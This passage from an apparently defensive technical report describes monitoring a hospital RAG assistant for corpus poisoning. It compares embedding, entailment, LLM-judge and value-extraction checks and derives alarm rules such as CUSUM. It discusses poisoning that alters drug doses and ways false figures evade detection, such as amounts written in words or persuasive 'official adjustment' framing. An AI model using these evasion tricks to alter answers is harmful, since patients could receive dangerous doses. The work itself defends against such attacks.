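Other embedding models have the same weakness. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Similarity thresholds also do not transfer between models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that, on the same sentence pairs, a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a human rating of 0.763 with one embedding model and 0.189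 with another. Embedding similarity can help to spot a refusal or an answer on the wrong subject, but it should not be used to decide whether a dose has changed.

### Two-way entailment

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In a two-way test, two answers count as the same only if each implies the other.

Answers that state a limit show why implication must be tested in both directions. Suppose the baseline limit is 4 g and a new answer dangerously raises it to 8 g. Anyone who takes no more than 4 g has also taken no more than 8 g, so in strict logic the baseline implies the new answer. Only testing whether the new answer implies the baseline reveals the change. If the new limit is 3 g instead, the new answer implies the baseline, but the baseline does not imply the new answer.

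Entailment models are small enough for an operator to run locally. A monitor compares each new answer with one baseline, or at most a few, so it avoids the objection from Hoche and colleagues that computation grows with the square of the number of answers. That objection applies to methods that compare many answers with one another.

Extra detail is the bigger problem. Suppose the new answer is "4 g in 24 hours, with at least four hours between doses". It implies the baseline, but the baseline does not imply the four-hour gap, so the two-way test reports a change. When Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question, an entailment model gave the pairs an average score of 0.29 out of 1.

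An entailment model can produce many false reports. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), a person labeled 900 answers from three language models, and an entailment model then checked whether a short reference answer implied each one. The entailment model flagged 468 of the 499 answers the person had accepted and missed 6 of the 401 that contained a false claim. Many of the answers were much longer than the reference. A monitor should produce fewer false reports because it compares answers from the same system, which are usually closer in length.

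More encouragingly, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that two-way entailment agreed with human groupings on 85% to 89% of answer pairs, slightly more often than a language model did. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a small entailment model matched a language model at finding errors in answers that stayed close to their source text, but was barely better than chance on summaries, which paraphrase more freely. "Eight 500 mg tablets" is hard to recognise as a paraphrase because it takes multiplication and a unit conversion.

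### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives the question, the baseline, the new answer and instructions on how to compare the two answers. It returns a verdict and, if requested, a reason. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a version in which software queries the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because the order can influence the verdict. Each reply scores 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match, and the software averages the two scores and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. A monitor should keep both scores as well as the average, because 0.5 can come from two partial matches or from conflicting verdicts of an exact match and no match.

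At half a second per call, asking the judge twice about each of the 3,200 daily answers would take a little under an hour. Judging should cost less than the queries if both use models of the same price, because the judge reads two short answers while the RAG system reads several passages.

Judges can be about as reliable as people on short answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) compared a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge with two people on 400 answers. The judge's agreement with each person, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.97 and 0.93, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.95. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

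Valjakka and colleagues found that the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. One version told judges to flag any claim that the reference did not support. The other told them to flag only contradictions and specific false details. Adding up the published error counts gives these rates:

| Judge and instruction | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | False answers missed |
|---|---|---|
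| GPT-5.4, flag unsupported claims | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, flag contradictions and false details | 15% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, flag unsupported claims | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, flag contradictions and false details | 11% | 14% |

Part of this error comes from long answers. Under the second instruction, the three best judges disagreed with the human label on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. This is another reason to prefer questions with short answers.

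The second instruction must also be modified before a monitor can use it. It counts a refusal as acceptable because a refusal contains no false claim. For a monitor, however, a refusal in place of "4 g" is a change and may result from a denial-of-service attack. The judge should therefore choose among three verdicts: same, changed and no answer.

Judges have also made mistakes with units. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) describes a manual check of three older judges on 100 maths answers, in which every error involved units. One judge had a false-positive rate of 15% because it was too lenient, and another had a false-negative rate of 10% because it was too harsh.

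A judge may also grade from what it learned in training instead of from the baseline. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they received. On science questions with randomly substituted references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference helped somewhat, but asking it to reason step by step made the problem worse on these questions.

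This matters whenever a local rule differs from common knowledge. Suppose the pharmacy committee has lowered the hospital's limit to 3 g and an attacker changes the answer back to 4 g. A judge that learned 4 g as the standard limit may accept the new answer. GPT-5's result suggests newer models are less prone to this error, though *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models could be more prone. The paper's evidence on GPT-5.2 comes from other tasks in which memory conflicted with the supplied text, so Lee and colleagues' direct test of judges deserves more weight.

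The operator can reduce the risk by asking the judge whether both answers state the same limit, rather than whether the new answer is correct. To assess correctness, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, and it might well accept 3 g because some labels do give that limit. Comparing the stated limits depends less on outside knowledge and should also help against persuasive text. Patil points out that an attacker can present a false figure as a recent official adjustment, which a judge asked about correctness might accept.

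### Extracting the key value

For numerical answers, software can find the value in the new answer, convert it to a standard unit and compare it with the value marked in the baseline. If the baseline value is 4 g, "4,000 mg" matches and "8 g" does not. The comparison takes a few milliseconds, and an investigator can see from the output exactly what changed.

RAGShield caught all 430 of the IRS attacks this way. It uses search patterns to find dollar amounts and percentages, identifies what each one refers to, and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the corpus. A separate component tracks when official figures are due to change. However, Patil created the attacks by altering amounts that the software had already extracted from at least two passages, so it was unlikely to overlook them. The reported false-positive rate of zero comes from 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no such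 amounts, so it doesn't measure how often the software would flag a genuine figure.

It failed more often on unusual formats. When Patil disguised the false figures, 43 of 139 got through, including amounts written in words, as "$15.5K", or as "103.3%" of the previous year's amount. In a small test with a language model, one of eight answers counted as a failure because the extraction did not match "$185.00" with "$185". *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) found a similar problem when a strict parser graded answers to questions whose quantities had been rewritten in another form. Many answers the parser marked wrong were recoverable on inspection.

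A monitor can handle a missing amount better than a document scanner can. When a document contains no recognisable amount, a scanner cannot determine whether it is harmless or disguised. The answer to the paracetamol question should contain an amount, so a monitor can report a missing one as a possible change. An attacker also has less control over the format of an answer than over that of a document, because the system's own model writes the answer.

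Choosing the right number is harder. "Take two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, at least four hours apart" contains four numbers, and none of them is the daily maximum. A language model can handle this step if the monitor prompts it for the maximum daily amount in grams according to the answer, without showing it the baseline. Ordinary software then compares the two numbers. The model can still misread the answer, but its training can no longer bias the comparison.

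### Answers whose key fact is not a number

Value extraction does not help when the important part of an answer is a condition or a warning. The hospital's full answer might be: "4 g in 24 hours for a healthy adult. Patients with liver disease need a lower limit. Do not combine with other products that contain paracetamol." An attacker could leave 4 g untouched and reverse the last sentence by deleting "not".

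Embedding similarity detects negation poorly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to the same sentence with "very well" added, and 0.98 to its negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that, in a simple example, most general-purpose embedding models failed to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation.

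Judges can miss omissions when they give one score to a whole answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one answer to a Thai bar exam question reached an acceptable conclusion but did not cite the exception that decided the case. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points. Three model judges each gave it between 5.5 and 6, though all three noted the missing citation. The examiners disagreed far more than the models did, so the right score is unclear. A monitor's operator should decide in advance which omissions matter.

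One way to detect a change is to break the baseline answer into separate statements and mark the essential ones. The three statements in the paracetamol answer are the limit, the exception for liver disease and the warning about other products. For each, a judge or an entailment model decides whether the new answer states it, contradicts it or leaves it out. This requires entailment only from the new answer to each statement, so a dropped warning counts as a change but harmless extra detail does not.

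*ListQA* (2026) gives some idea of how accurate item-by-item judging can be. A model judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items from list-style answers. If each verdict had a 92.8% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three verdicts on the paracetamol answer would be right 80% of the time, but all ten on a longer answer only 47%. The operator should therefore mark only the statements whose loss would do harm.

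A checklist of required statements also misses dangerous additions. An answer could include all three original statements and then add "Patients in severe pain may take 8 g." The monitor needs a second check for any new exception, permission or condition that changes what a reader may do. A checklist can miss changes to eligibility rules too. If a benefit requires low income *and* residence, replacing "and" with "or" keeps both conditions but admits many more people. The baseline should state how the conditions combine, and the operator can add a monitored question about somebody who meets only one of them.

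### Testing the comparison before relying on it

General accuracy figures cannot show whether a method will work on one hospital's questions. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which some edits should reverse a judge's verdict and others should not. For the paracetamol question, the operator could measure missed changes by changing the limit, deleting the liver warning or reversing "do not combine". The operator could then measure false reports by rewording the original answer, converting grams to milligrams or adding a correct detail.

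The test is worth running even with a capable judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the content of 493 responses to see whether a judge would reverse its verdicts, and it did so only 37.7% of the time. The judge was assessing conversations against written criteria, and according to the study, unclear criteria or badly constructed responses may explain some of the failures. Comparing two drug doses should be much easier, but the operator can check that with a few dozen examples.

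A practical monitor would probably combine methods. Exact matching passes identical answers, value extraction checks the numbers, and a judge checks the essential statements and any additions. If value extraction and the judge disagree about whether the answer has changed, a person should read both answers.

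## How much answers change when nothing is wrong

The assistant may answer the paracetamol question differently from one run to the next even when nobody has attacked the hospital's corpus and the pharmacy committee has changed nothing. Usually only the wording changes, but occasionally the answer changes from 4 g to 3 g. The operator needs to know how often facts change under these conditions. Many published figures count any change in the text, which makes the facts in the answers look much less stable than they are.

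### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that at temperature 1, at the point where the dose appears, the model gives the correct dose, "4", a probability of 99% and "3" a probability of 1%. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the odds of the correct dose from 99:1 to $99^5$:1, or almost ten billion to one. But if two tokens start at 55% and 45%, the less likely one still appears 27% of the time at 0.2. Choices between two wordings are often that close. A model that has just read the dose in a retrieved passage should strongly favour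 the right number, unless the passages disagree.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested this with RAG questions about the annual reports of three American banks. At temperature 0, a small 7-billion-parameter model gave identical outputs every time. At temperature 0.2, its consistency on these questions fell to 56.25%, but stayed at 100% for writing database queries and summaries. Only exact matches counted as consistent, so many of the differences may have been only in wording.

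An operator could run the monitor's queries at temperature 0 to reduce this noise. But the monitor would then test a slightly different system from the one nurses use, and its queries would be easier to recognise in a log.

### Differences that remain at temperature 0

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the main cause to the way servers group requests.

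Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. As a result, token scores can vary very slightly with how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text is generated from that choice.

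Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. The company's post describes only this first split, so the texts may have differed in fact further on. When the company replaced the server's arithmetic routines with ones that ignore batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of these routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A hospital that runs its own model could accept that slowdown, but one that rents a model usually can't choose which routines the server uses.

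Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured changes in wording and in answers separately. They put eight sets of multiple-choice questions to five models, ten times each, at temperature 0. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Questions | Same wording all ten times | Same answer all ten times |
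|---|---|---|
| Putting three objects in order | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| Spotting a humorous change to a film or band name | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

On the film and band names, the wording varied on every question, but the answer varied on fewer than one in twenty.

A monitor compares one new answer with one baseline, so requiring all ten runs to agree is stricter than necessary. If even one of the ten answers differs from the rest, at least 9 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, which is 20%. The chance that two answers differ is therefore between one fifth of the share of unstable questions and the full share. This gives 0.1% to 0.4% for ordering objects, 1% to 5% for the names and 7% to 33% for accounting.

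Atil and colleagues also found that answers varied less when the model's output was shorter, which is another reason to use questions with short answers. The models they tested are old, and some of the disagreement may come from the software that extracted the answers.

Newer models still contradict themselves sometimes. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about computer security and privacy to five models, ten times each, and used an entailment model to check whether the answers supported one another. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. Claude said in one run that HTTPS, the secure web protocol, guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. The percentages could be too high, because a question passed if its average score exceeded 0.5,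 which leaves room for an occasional contradiction. They could also be too low, because entailment models tend to penalise harmless extra detail.

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports highly consistent answers to 15 questions about bird flu, each asked 30 times in its original form and in five rephrased forms. But it measured consistency by embedding similarity, so the scores are weak evidence of whether any facts changed.

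### Silent changes to the model or its instructions

When a company rents a model over the internet, the provider may change it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, partly because the June version was less likely to follow a request to reason step by step.

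Providers also make smaller changes, such as storing the model's parameters less precisely to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test that detects such changes from text alone. An auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the provider, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If $k$ is that count, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy, and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the provider, the distance between the two sources is

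$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

The distance is zero if answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical change 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model) offering versions of Meta's Llama, and 11 differed from the model Meta had released. An operator can check whether a model has changed over time by using the model's earlier answers in place of the trusted copy's.

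Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper method that works when providers reveal token probabilities. They sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary even when the model doesn't change, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests and compared each average with the next. To avoid false alarms, they counted only shifts that were both large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

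The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The 14 endpoints run by Fireworks averaged 2.2 a year, while 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one said it makes changes regularly. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly tracking costs 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, supplied the probabilities it requires.

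Each test can show when the model changed, which helps an investigator later separate the effect of the model from the effect of the corpus. Neither test shows whether a model change has affected the answer about paracetamol.

A provider can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, without changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

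Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compiled the most extensive record of daily answers in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*. They asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Even at temperature 0 and without web access, the answers fluctuated from day to day. They also shifted abruptly on three dates and did not shift back. OpenAI's move to a newer version of GPT-4o explains the shift on October 2. The shift on September 3 affected both Claude and GPT models, and its cause is unknown.

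The cause may have been a change in the researchers' own software. They switched to a different Perplexity model at about that date, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted even though they were requesting a fixed, dated version of it. An operator should therefore also record the version of the monitor's code.

Most of the changes that Cen and colleagues describe are mild. When asked to forecast vote shares, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first replied that an accurate prediction was "not possible". After September 3, it typically apologised and said it could not predict the result. The study measured these shifts by embedding similarity, so it cannot show how often a fact changed.

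### Re-indexing and harmless new documents

Most systems use approximate search because comparing a question with every vector in a large corpus takes too long. A common method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the question. It can miss some of the nearest passages, but this does not necessarily make answers vary. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) built several kinds of index five times each from the same vectors, with the same random seeds, and got identical search results every time.

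Rebuilding an HNSW index can change the search results if the documents are added in a different order, because the index's links depend on that order. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) reports that shuffling the order changed recall (the share of the ten nearest vectors that the search found) by about 2 percentage points on one dataset and 0.12 on another. A change of 2 points amounts to one passage in every five searches, and most of those passages will not affect the answer.

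Replacing the embedding model has a much larger effect. When Wang and Tallent ran the same 100 questions through three embedding models, any two models had only 43% to 54% of their top 50 documents in common. After such a change, an operator should expect new passages behind nearly every baseline and recheck all the baselines.

New documents can also push old ones out of the results. Wang and Tallent added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, and about 20% of the original top 50 dropped out. The documents that remained kept their order. Simple arithmetic predicts this figure. If $m$ new documents resemble the $n$ old ones, the expected share of new documents among the results is

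$$\frac{m}{n+m},$$

which here is 1,980 divided by 9,900, or 20%. By the same formula, a hospital that adds 10 documents to 10,000 should see about 0.1% of its retrieved passages change. With ten passages per question, about one question in 100 would get a new one. Real additions are less evenly spread, and a new guideline on pain relief may displace several passages on paracetamol while leaving every other topic alone.

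A new passage usually supports the same answer as the old one. Ning and Li enlarged a corpus sevenfold in their experiment. The formula implies that about 86% of the retrieved passages would be new if the added documents resembled the old ones, yet only a tenth of the questions moved from one repeated answer to a different one. Their method subtracts the disagreement between two runs on the same corpus, so that the model's ordinary noise doesn't count as an effect of the new documents. A monitor can do the same if the operator measures that noise beforehand.

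### Repeated questions to live systems

All these causes act together in AI search engines. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared successive AI summaries that Google gave for the same query. Only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text, and 0.24% cited exactly the same pages. But *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search over Reddit, found that the language of the answers stayed similar even though identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources.

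Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, tested whether the verdict itself changed. They asked five AI search systems questions that allow only yes, no or a mixed answer, then repeated them after five minutes and after 24 hours. Google's summary, for example, correctly said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then said five minutes later that it does. Depending on the system, between 9% and 27% of verdicts changed within five minutes, even with the temperature at 0 where the system allowed it, and between 10% and 28% changed after 24 hours. Since waiting a day made so little difference, most of this variation must be noise from one request to the next.

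Answers to a monitor's questions would probably change less often than these rates. The researchers took their questions from real chatbot conversations, and many had no settled answer. They also counted a move from "yes" to "mixed" as a change. In the same study, they asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. Four of the systems made no mistakes, and Google's summaries made one, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia. The researchers did not report repeating these questions, but a system that is almost always right cannot change its answers often.

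Studies of health questions are closer to the hospital's case, but they are small. *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* covers 16 questions about a urological condition. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tests three chatbots on diabetes drugs during fasting, and *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tests three chatbots on 12 clinical scenarios. The table lists their results alongside those for AI search.

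| Study | Time between answers | What changed | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | 5 minutes | Verdict of yes, no or mixed | 9% to 27% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | 24 hours | The same | 10% to 28% |
| *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* | 4 days | Accuracy rating | 2 of 16 answers |
| *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* | 2 weeks | Accuracy rating | 32.6% |
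| The same | 2 weeks | Safety rating | 16.7% |
| *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* | 11 months | Response to the scenario | 4 to 7 of 12 |

A changed rating is weak evidence that the facts in an answer changed. An answer can lose a mark for omitting a detail, and raters may be inconsistent. An answer can also change from one error to another without affecting its rating. The thyroid study recorded changes in the responses themselves, but the chatbots' versions changed during those 11 months, and some of the newer versions incorporated updated guidelines. Its figures therefore mix noise with model changes and legitimate updates.

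### An estimate for a controlled corpus

Across these studies, the chance that a repeated answer differs factually from its baseline ranges from about 0.1% to 28%. The lowest figure comes from easy multiple-choice questions at temperature 0, and the highest from an AI search engine using the open web to answer loosely framed questions. Most of this variation comes from differences in the questions and systems.

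A hospital's assistant should be near the lower end, because its corpus changes only when somebody edits it, the monitored questions have short, settled answers, and the operator can fix the model version. A reasonable range for such a system is 0.1% to 5%, with 1% as a working figure. This range is a judgement, since none of these studies measured how often the facts in the answers change in a RAG system with a fixed corpus and high-stakes questions. It excludes days when the provider changes the model, which may change many answers at once. Answers may also vary more in systems where the model decides what to search for, because two runs can retrieve different passages.

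The operator can replace this estimate with a measurement by freezing the corpus and asking each of the 800 monitored wordings ten times. This gives 8,000 answers and costs about $3 for Korn's plain design. Spreading the requests over a day covers both busy and quiet periods on the server. The measurement will include the comparison method's own errors, which is useful because they will also affect the live monitor.

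Such a test gives a good average but little information about any single question. Ten identical answers to a question are still compatible with a true rate of change as high as 26%. Questions whose answers change need investigation before they join the list. If the paracetamol answer alternates between 4 g and 3 g, the corpus may contain an outdated leaflet that contradicts the current guidance, and removing it would help the nurses and improve the monitoring.

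## Alarm rules and the false positives to expect

Suppose the hospital monitors 200 questions, each in one wording, and runs the monitor once a day. Each answer differs from its baseline by chance 5% of the time, the pessimistic end of the range estimated above for a controlled corpus. If every difference triggered an alert, noise alone would produce

$$200 \times 365 \times 0.05 = 3{,}650$$

alerts a year, or ten a day. The alarm rule sets how much evidence of a change the monitor needs before it alerts anyone. A stricter rule produces fewer noise alerts, but it can also delay the alert when the corpus really has been poisoned.

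### Asking each question five times

A chance difference often disappears when the monitor asks again, whereas a poisoned passage stays in the corpus and keeps changing the answer. The monitor can therefore ask each question five times per run and issue an alert only if at least three answers differ from the baseline. If each answer differs with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least $r$ differences is

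$$P(X\ge r)=\sum_{k=r}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k},$$

where $\binom{5}{k}$ counts the ways to choose which $k$ of the five answers differ. With $p=0.05$ and $r=3$ the sum is

$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2+5(0.05)^4(0.95)+(0.05)^5\approx 0.00116.$$

The monitor checks 200 questions every day, or 73,000 a year, so this rule gives about 85 noise alerts a year. Requiring four differences leaves only the last two terms, which add up to 0.00003 and give about 2 noise alerts a year.

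Now suppose poison changes 80% of the answers to a monitored question. The same sum with $p=0.8$ gives the chance that a single run catches it:

$$P(X\ge 3)=0.205+0.410+0.328\approx 0.94,\qquad P(X\ge 4)=0.410+0.328\approx 0.74.$$

The three-of-five rule catches the poison more often than alerting on any single difference, which catches it 80% of the time and produces 43 times as many noise alerts. The four-of-five rule misses about a quarter of attacks on the first run but has a 93% chance of catching one within two runs.

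These results depend heavily on the noise rate. At 1%, the working figure from the previous section, alerting on any difference gives 730 noise alerts a year, and the three-of-five rule gives fewer than one. An operator should measure the noise rate before adopting a stricter rule, because at 1% a four-of-five rule would slow detection and prevent fewer than one noise alert a year.

Asking each question five times raises daily queries from 200 to 1,000. By Korn's estimates, 1,000 queries cost about a third of a dollar for the plain RAG design and a little over $60 for the most attack-resistant one. A cheaper version asks once and sends the other four queries only if the first answer differs. It needs about 240 queries a day and gives about 51 noise alerts a year, but it catches the poison on the first run only 78% of the time, because one answer in five still looks normal.

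### Where independence fails

The binomial sum assumes that all questions are equally noisy and that the five answers are independent draws, and neither is likely to be quite true. Suppose ten of the 200 questions have answers that differ from the baseline half the time, while the other 190 differ 2.6% of the time. The average is still 5%, but the three-of-five rule now gives about 1,840 noise alerts a year instead of 85, nearly all of them from those ten questions.

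The frozen-corpus test described in the previous section can reveal this problem. It collects ten answers to each of 800 wordings, or 1,600 groups of five. If every answer differed independently 5% of the time, about two groups would contain three or more differences. In the uneven example, about 40 would. The operator can then repair or drop the unstable questions, or give each question a threshold based on its own history, as Chauvin and colleagues did for the endpoints they tracked.

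Answers from the same run also share causes. A harmless new passage, a rebuilt index or an unannounced model update can change all five answers to a question, and asking again will not help because the cause remains. It may also affect many questions on the same day. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model's successive outputs as a dependent process, since the context, the retrieval system and the model all influence them and can change over time. Old calibrations may not hold after such a change, so a hospital that upgrades its model should measure the noise again rather than assume that last year's 5% still applies.

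Kirsten and colleagues' results on AI search are mildly reassuring here, because most of the noise they saw arose separately in each request. But their averages could hide a few very unstable questions.

Dependence also affects the chance of catching an attack. "Poison changes 80% of answers" could mean that each answer has an 80% chance of being false, or that the poison changes every answer to 80% of the targeted questions and no answer to the rest. In the second case, all these rules catch the attack on 80% of targeted questions in the first run, and repeating the questions catches no more. The remaining questions would still have correct answers, though, so the monitor would miss no false answers there.

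### Adding up evidence over several runs

The rules so far evaluate each run separately, like the charts Shewhart designed for factory quality control in the 1920s. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, note that such rules are easy to implement but can be very slow to detect small changes because they ignore earlier observations. In 1954, E. S. Page published an alternative, CUSUM (cumulative sum), which accumulates evidence across observations.

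CUSUM keeps a running score for each question. After every run it adds the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the result would be if the answer were poisoned, divided by how likely it would be if nothing were wrong. With the same 5% and 80%, and one query per question per run, the two possible steps are

$$\log\frac{0.80}{0.05}=+2.77\ \text{for a difference},\qquad \log\frac{0.20}{0.95}=-1.56\ \text{for a match}.$$

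The score after run $n$ is

$$W_n=\max\{0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell_n\},\qquad W_0=0,$$

where $\ell_n$ is the step for that run. The monitor issues an alert when the score exceeds a threshold $b$ and then resets it to zero.

With a threshold of 5, if the paracetamol answer differs from its baseline on Monday and Tuesday, the score goes from 0 to 2.77 to 5.55 and triggers an alert. If Tuesday's answer matches instead, the score drops to 1.21. Differences on Wednesday and Thursday then raise it to 3.99 and 6.76, so the alert comes on Thursday. A single difference followed by two matches brings the score back to zero.

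Without the floor at zero, a year of ordinary answers would push the score down to about −490, and an attack would then need more than eight months to raise it to the threshold.

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* gives an equivalent formula for yes-or-no observations, in which a difference adds $1-k$ to the score and a match subtracts $k$. According to the 2012 paper, the score can take only certain values, so usually no threshold produces exactly the desired false-alarm rate. The practical choice is the lowest threshold that keeps the rate under the limit.

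### The trade between delay and false alarms

Halme and Koivunen show that when nothing is wrong, the average number of runs before a false alarm is at least $e^b$, where $b$ is the threshold. A threshold of 5 therefore guarantees an average of at least 148 runs per question. In this example, the average calculated from the possible sequences of matches and differences is higher, at about 400 runs. With 200 questions, that makes about 180 false alarms a year.

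The other result concerns delay. If $\gamma$ is the average number of runs before a false alarm, then for large $\gamma$ the shortest achievable detection delay is about

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{I},\qquad I=0.8(2.77)-0.2(1.56)\approx 1.91.$$

Here $I$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different the poisoned and normal answers look. It equals the average step in the score while poison is changing 80% of the answers. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 1.2 runs to the delay.

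The table compares the rules, assuming independent answers, 5% noise and poison that changes 80% of answers. The last column counts runs from the poison's arrival through the run that triggers the alert.

| Alarm rule | Queries a day | Noise alerts a year | Caught in first run | Average runs to alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 200 | 3,650 | 80% | 1.3 |
| Three of five | 1,000 | 85 | 94% | 1.1 |
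| Four of five | 1,000 | 2 | 74% | 1.4 |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 200 | 180 | 0% | 2.8 |
| CUSUM, threshold 8 | 200 | 9 | 0% | 4.4 |
| CUSUM on five answers, threshold 8 | 1,000 | 2 | 74% | 1.3 |

Under the last rule, the monitor asks the question five times per run and adds all five steps to the score together. Four differences in one run trigger an alert, as do three differences in each of two consecutive runs. This rule gives almost the same number of noise alerts as the four-of-five rule, but has a 97% chance of catching the poison within two runs, compared with 93%.

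CUSUM with a single query is useful when queries are expensive, but a threshold of 8 leaves nurses exposed to a false drug dose for more than four days on average, so five queries are better for the most dangerous questions. Because the delay is measured in runs, the operator can also shorten it to about a day by running the monitor four times a day, but this would quadruple the yearly number of noise alerts.

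No rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, as Halme and Koivunen explain. This holds only if the observations are independent and the probabilities before and after the change are known. The operator can measure the 5% before the change, but the 80% after it is a guess about an attacker. If the poison changes only 30% of answers, a CUSUM designed for 80% loses 0.26 points per run on average and reaches a threshold of 5 only when changed answers happen to cluster. The average time to an alert rises from 2.8 runs to about 13.

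Designing the rule to detect poison that changes 30% of answers makes each match subtract only 0.31, so scattered differences can add up. This weaker poison is still harder to detect, because $I$ falls to 0.32 and the delay formula gives about six times as many runs for the same rate of false alarms. But it also misleads fewer users each day.

### Correcting for 200 questions

An alarm rule that looks strict for one question can still raise frequent false alarms when applied to 200. Under the three-of-five rule, each question has a 0.116% chance of a false alarm on a given day, but the chance of at least one among the 200 questions is 21%.

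A Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5% per run, each question must stay below

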